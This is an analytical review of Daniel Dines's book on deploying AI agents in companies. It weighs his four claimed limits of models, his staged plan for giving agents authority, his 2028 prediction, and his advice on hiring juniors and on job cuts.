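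A company that follows this advice needs robots, orchestration software and a written description of its work, and UiPath sells products for all of them. Dines says in the introduction that companies like his benefit from the conclusion, and calls this his "declared bias". He made the same disclosure in an earlier essay, *The Self and the Machine*. In *CEO of an automation platform explains how he wrote a 168-page book*, Brady (2026) quotes him as saying that the book and UiPath's strategy "evolved together", so the book can't count as independent support for the strategy.

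The serious alternative to Dines's plan is a general agent, a strong model with memory and standard tools that a company connects to its systems and leaves to work out the rest. Dines accepts that such agents are powerful, but argues that the software and rules around them must be specific to each company. He gives four reasons, which he calls structural limits.

### Models do not learn on the job

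Dines writes that if a new senior employee and an agent have the same access for a year, only the employee changes. She notices who has gone quiet in meetings, and people need to correct her only once. The agent starts each task afresh and looks up what it needs, but it can't look up what nobody recorded, such as which policies the company enforces and which it ignores.

Dines compares this with bridge. Partners must disclose what their bids mean, but a pair who have played ten thousand hands together understand each other far better than their written system alone would allow. In 2022, a program beat eight world champions at a restricted form of the game that left out the bidding. He says no program has yet mastered the full game.

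However, if a clerk corrects an agent and the system saves the correction, the agent can use it next time. Dines's own design relies on this, since it stores reviewers' reasons with each case. The company's system then learns even though the model does not. Dines's answer is that "memory is a very different thing from learning", according to *'LLMs don't learn'* (Constantin, 2026), which reported it from the September conference.

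The difference hardly matters for a simple fact, such as which supplier prefers a phone call, but it matters more in new situations. Dines thinks an experienced person who has seen two cases of a new kind of fraud will understand the pattern, while a model will mostly imitate patterns it has read about. He supports this with evidence from games and puzzles rather than measurements from offices.

Dines would change his mind if a model with the same access as a new employee could learn the job as quickly as she does, from a handful of live situations, without the company writing everything down first. That is a good test, and a model might well pass it. He would still have an argument about control. A bank may not want an agent whose behaviour changes with every day's work, because someone has to approve those changes and auditors have to trace them.

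### Models have no lasting self

Dines takes this argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people have desires about their own desires. A salesperson who wants to close a deal may also want to be someone who doesn't mislead customers, and may lose the deal as a result. Dines says a model has no such commitments of its own, and that its preferences come from outside and last until someone changes them.

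Dines takes no position on whether models are conscious. He says most jobs don't need this kind of self because someone else sets the goals and limits. In his view, it matters in a few positions, where people act on a hunch, defend the company's standards even when doing so hurts them, or have a customer's personal trust.

A company could reply that it needs the behaviour, whatever produces it. Dines's account of writing the book supports that reply. Claude and ChatGPT reviewed the manuscript dozens of times, and neither suggested moving a certain chapter to the front, a change he eventually decided on himself. He concludes that the original ideas have to come from people. But he had only asked the models what was wrong with the book. When he asked what the best book that could be made from the material would be, they argued for his change within minutes. A standing instruction to ask that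 question might have been enough to produce the suggestion.

To persuade him, a system would have to keep a stable identity for months or years, develop taste from working inside one organisation, and start useful work that nobody assigned. It would also have to behave differently after damaging its reputation. This is the least practical of his four arguments, and he left it out when he listed the limits of AI at the September conference.

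### Models do not bear consequences

Some years ago a fraudster posing as Dines on WhatsApp asked one of his senior executives for a large, urgent and secret bank transfer. A forged email backed up the request. The amount was within the executive's approval limit, so no rule required a second signature, and a colleague in accounting began the payment. But the colleague felt uneasy about a large, rushed transfer on a Friday afternoon and messaged the chief accounting officer. The company discovered the forgery within hours and stopped the payment.

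Dines argues that people take more care as the stakes rise because they have something to lose, whereas a model handles a huge transfer no more carefully than a $40 refund. It also has trouble learning from its mistakes because, for example, a wrongly denied insurance claim may not come to light for months. He therefore wants a person to approve any action that commits the company. In Dubai in November, he said that even an email to a customer can do so (Dina, 2026, *‘People will have to steer all this AI’*).

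The story is weaker evidence than it seems. The fraud fooled the senior executive, who had as much to lose as anyone. A rule requiring staff to phone the person requesting any large payment to a new account would probably have stopped the fraud without anyone having a hunch, and the company tightened its controls afterwards. Software can apply stricter checks to larger amounts even though it has no job at stake.

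Dines is right that nobody can sue or fire a model, so a person or company has to answer for what the model does. That will probably remain true however good models become. But it doesn't mean that a model will be careless, or that someone must approve every case. Dines says he would reconsider if agents could keep their error rates low as conditions changed, while deciding alone within written limits and with people checking only a sample.

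### Models are not exact

A language model produces its answers from probabilities, but a payroll has to be right every time. Dines calls exactness the "keystone" and expects the other three limits to ease sooner, as agents gain memory and companies record more of their work. He was less hopeful at the conference, where he said he saw no technology on the horizon that would fix agents' lack of consequences, learning or exactness.

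Dines bases his argument on how errors compound over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each of 100 independent steps right 99.1% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.991 to the 100th power, or about 40%. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 99%. For the whole task to succeed 99.99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9999% of the time, which allows about one mistake in a million steps.

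If mistakes are independent, a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real mistakes often cluster, because one badly written contract can cause trouble at every step that uses it. At one extreme, 0.9% of tasks go wrong at every step and the rest have no mistakes, so 99.1% of tasks succeed. At the other, no task has more than one mistake, so 90% of tasks fail and 10% succeed. The same per-step error rate is therefore consistent with any success rate from 10% to 99.1%.

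Checking changes the result even more. The table below uses the same 99.1% figure and the same assumption of independence. It also assumes that the check never rejects correct work, and that a task stops and waits for a person if the last attempt fails the check.

| Checking after each step | 100-step tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Catches half of mistakes, one retry | 63% |
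| Catches 95% of mistakes, one retry | 95% |
| Catches every mistake, one retry | 99.2% |
| Catches every mistake, two retries | 99.99% |

An agent that makes nine mistakes in a thousand steps meets the standard Dines sets for payroll if it has a perfect check and two retries. Perfect checks exist for some questions, such as whether the two sides of a ledger balance, but not for whether a contract clause covers an unusual case. A second model used as the check may have the same weaknesses as the first and miss many of its mistakes. Retries also help only before a step takes effect, since a company can't unsend a payment.

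Dines accepts that checking works, but says the exactness then comes from the checker. He would change his view only if companies trusted neural networks themselves with exact operations, on any input and through long processes. So almost any success by an agent with good tools supports his view.

This also makes Dines's most durable limit a weak argument for buying software from UiPath, though it is still a good argument for using ordinary software. A general agent can write a program, test it and use it to do the calculation, without anyone first describing how the company works. The need for that description comes mainly from the limits on learning and consequences, which Dines expects to ease.

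Some of the laboratory evidence Dines cites is also dated. In a 2023 experiment, researchers replaced words such as "pick up" in a simple block-stacking puzzle with terms that meant nothing in that setting. The rules stayed the same, but the models' performance collapsed. Dines acknowledges that later models do better on the altered puzzle, though still worse than on the original. He also notes that limits on output length partly caused models' well-known 2025 failure on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

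### Agents that work through the screen

An agent with "computer use" operates programs through the screen, as UiPath's UI Agent does. Dines writes that no such agent yet reliably completes consequential work, despite billions of dollars of investment. Every program has its own layout and conventions, which its maker can change overnight. Older systems often can't distinguish an agent from an employee, offer no clean way to undo its actions, and record only that someone clicked.

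Dines offers little evidence of how well agents perform. He cites OSWorld, a 2024 test of routine tasks in desktop programs, and says the best agents complete meaningfully fewer of them than people do. He gives no figures because they change too quickly to put in a book. For the same reason, the comparison may no longer hold at the end of 2026.

Dines says equal scores would not change his conclusion, because the test measures whether an agent finishes a task, not whether a company can hold anyone accountable for it. Mistakes in the test are also harmless, so a high score would not show whether agents are reliable enough to handle real payments. Establishing that would require error rates from live systems.

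In an addendum that fills most of the book's last quarter, Dines answers objections. One is that driverless taxis already act alone inside mapped areas, so an agent could do the same within a familiar process. He replies that a city street can never be made predictable, but a process stable enough for an agent to run alone can become a script, which is cheaper and exact. He also says an agent can't be trusted with a process whose screens change too often for a script.

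The first half of that reply is convincing, but the second half is less so. An agent that can cope with a moved button is most useful where scripts keep breaking, and a company could restrict it to small, reversible actions. Dines has a better point about approvals. An agent that has reached a "Submit" button can't wait hours for a manager to approve the action, because the session may expire or the data behind the screen may change. He recommends using these agents mainly for research, and wants software makers to give them read-only accounts.

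### How an agent earns authority

Dines describes four stages, in which the person's role narrows as evidence about the agent builds up.

| Stage | The person | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrates the work and carries results from one step to the next | Answers questions and drafts on request |
| 2 | Supervises, corrects and accepts the work | Completes a defined task while she watches |
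| 3 | Reviews proposals | Starts when, say, a claim arrives, and works unattended |
| 4 | Handles exceptions and sets the limits | Handles routine cases, which people audit |

An agent earns authority over one kind of decision at a time. At an insurer, it might handle routine document requests at stage four and propose standard coverage decisions at stage three, while an experienced adjuster still leads on an unusual injury. The company sets error thresholds in advance, and the agent loses authority automatically if it exceeds them. Installing a better model doesn't let it skip a stage.

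By stage four, "humans decide" means only that people choose the policy, and they no longer see most cases. UiPath's marketing department may already work this way. Its chief marketing officer, Michael Atalla, told Dina (2026) in *‘AI slop is a real thing’* that a colleague had built an agent that changes the company's advertisements around the clock. At that pace, people presumably set limits rather than approve each change. Advertising is a sensible place to try this because the company can quickly withdraw a bad advertisement.

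Where mistakes are rare and expensive, gathering evidence that an agent is reliable takes a long time. As a rule of thumb, if an agent handles n cases without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 cases without a mistake, or 300 working days for a team that reviews 100 a day. Even then, the record would mostly show that the agent agreed with its reviewers, who may also be wrong.

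The early months may also be expensive. Dines told a Paris conference in July that fixing a faulty proposal can take longer than doing the job itself (Constantin, 2026, *Daniel Dines says not hiring juniors is a mistake*). A company might therefore lose money at stage three before it has enough evidence to reach stage four.

### The 2028 prediction

In his one dated prediction, Dines writes that "wherever a large regulated enterprise runs a high-consequence workflow with real autonomy", it will be doing so inside an engineered environment by the end of 2028. That environment will include a description of the work, decision rights, permissions, audit, rollback and people who validate exceptions. He rules out "a general agent dropped into legacy systems and left to learn". He adds that his framework weakens if broad deployment proves him wrong.

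Dines predicts only what will surround the agents that large companies trust with important work. He doesn't predict that they will refuse to trust general agents with it, though a short summary can give that impression. If no large company gives an agent real autonomy by 2028, he will be right by default, because there will be no case to test his prediction.

The prediction is also easy to satisfy. Banks and insurers already restrict what each account can do and keep audit logs, so an agent connected to their systems tomorrow would be subject to both. Regulators could require the rest even if models had none of the four limits. Dines also counts a description written with AI's help as support for his argument. The Next Web's *UiPath founder Daniel Dines has written a book* praises him for naming the evidence against his argument, but his terms make it easy for him to claim he was right.

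A fairer test would focus on the written description. The prediction should count as wrong if, by the end of 2028, many large banks and insurers let agents settle claims or approve loans after learning the company's practices from old cases and emails, without anyone first writing and approving a description of those practices. The agents would also have to make costly mistakes no more often than the staff do. The prediction would still be wrong if the companies used permissions and logs to control the agents. One or two such companies would not refute it, because Dines specifies broad deployment.

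### Juniors, job cuts and expensive agents

Dines expects AI to absorb much of what he calls playbook work, in which a trained person applies a method that someone else designed, such as an associate valuing a company with a partner's model. He thinks this layer of professional work will shrink, but gives no timetable and says the evidence so far is mixed. He cites a Stanford study that found falling employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis suggesting that remote work may explain much of young workers' difficulty.

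Dines still tells companies to hire juniors, because nobody becomes a trusted senior employee without spending years in the company. He says juniors should write fewer first drafts and spend more time watching people make decisions, checking real cases and meeting customers.

He also warns executives against cutting staff because they expect AI to replace them. He says they should first describe the work, build the automation, run it and redesign the jobs, and only then decide how many people they need. Otherwise they may dismiss the people who know how the work is done before anyone has written it down. Constantin (2026) reports in *UiPath's Daniel Dines on AI, jobs, and anxiety* that Dines gave a similar warning on UiPath's podcast and admitted that he too feels anxious about AI and careers.

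In November, however, Dines said he would always give a task to an AI agent that did it as well as a person, "even if it's more expensive than the human". In *Daniel Dines on AI agents, tokenless automation and having no plan B* (Dina, 2026), he said that technology always gets cheaper and that the larger gain is in productivity.

These views are compatible if agents take over tasks while companies go on training people, but training then becomes more expensive. Juniors used to cover part of their cost by doing simple work as they learned. If an agent does that work, the company pays for both the agent and a junior who produces little at first, and a competitor may later hire her away. Dines replies that companies that stop training juniors will end up paying a premium for senior people, who will lack the trust that comes from years in the company. That is a good reason to keep hiring some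 juniors, but probably fewer than before. Dines also expects companies to employ fewer people, each with more responsibility.

UiPath's own job cuts fit Dines's advice less well. The board approved the July 2024 cuts only five weeks after his return and almost ten months before the company launched its agent platform. UiPath was responding to weak growth, so this was not quite the mistake he warns about. But he also writes that executives who choose the number first will bend the analysis to fit it, and five weeks was very little time to study the work of about 420 people. He does not discuss those cuts in the book.
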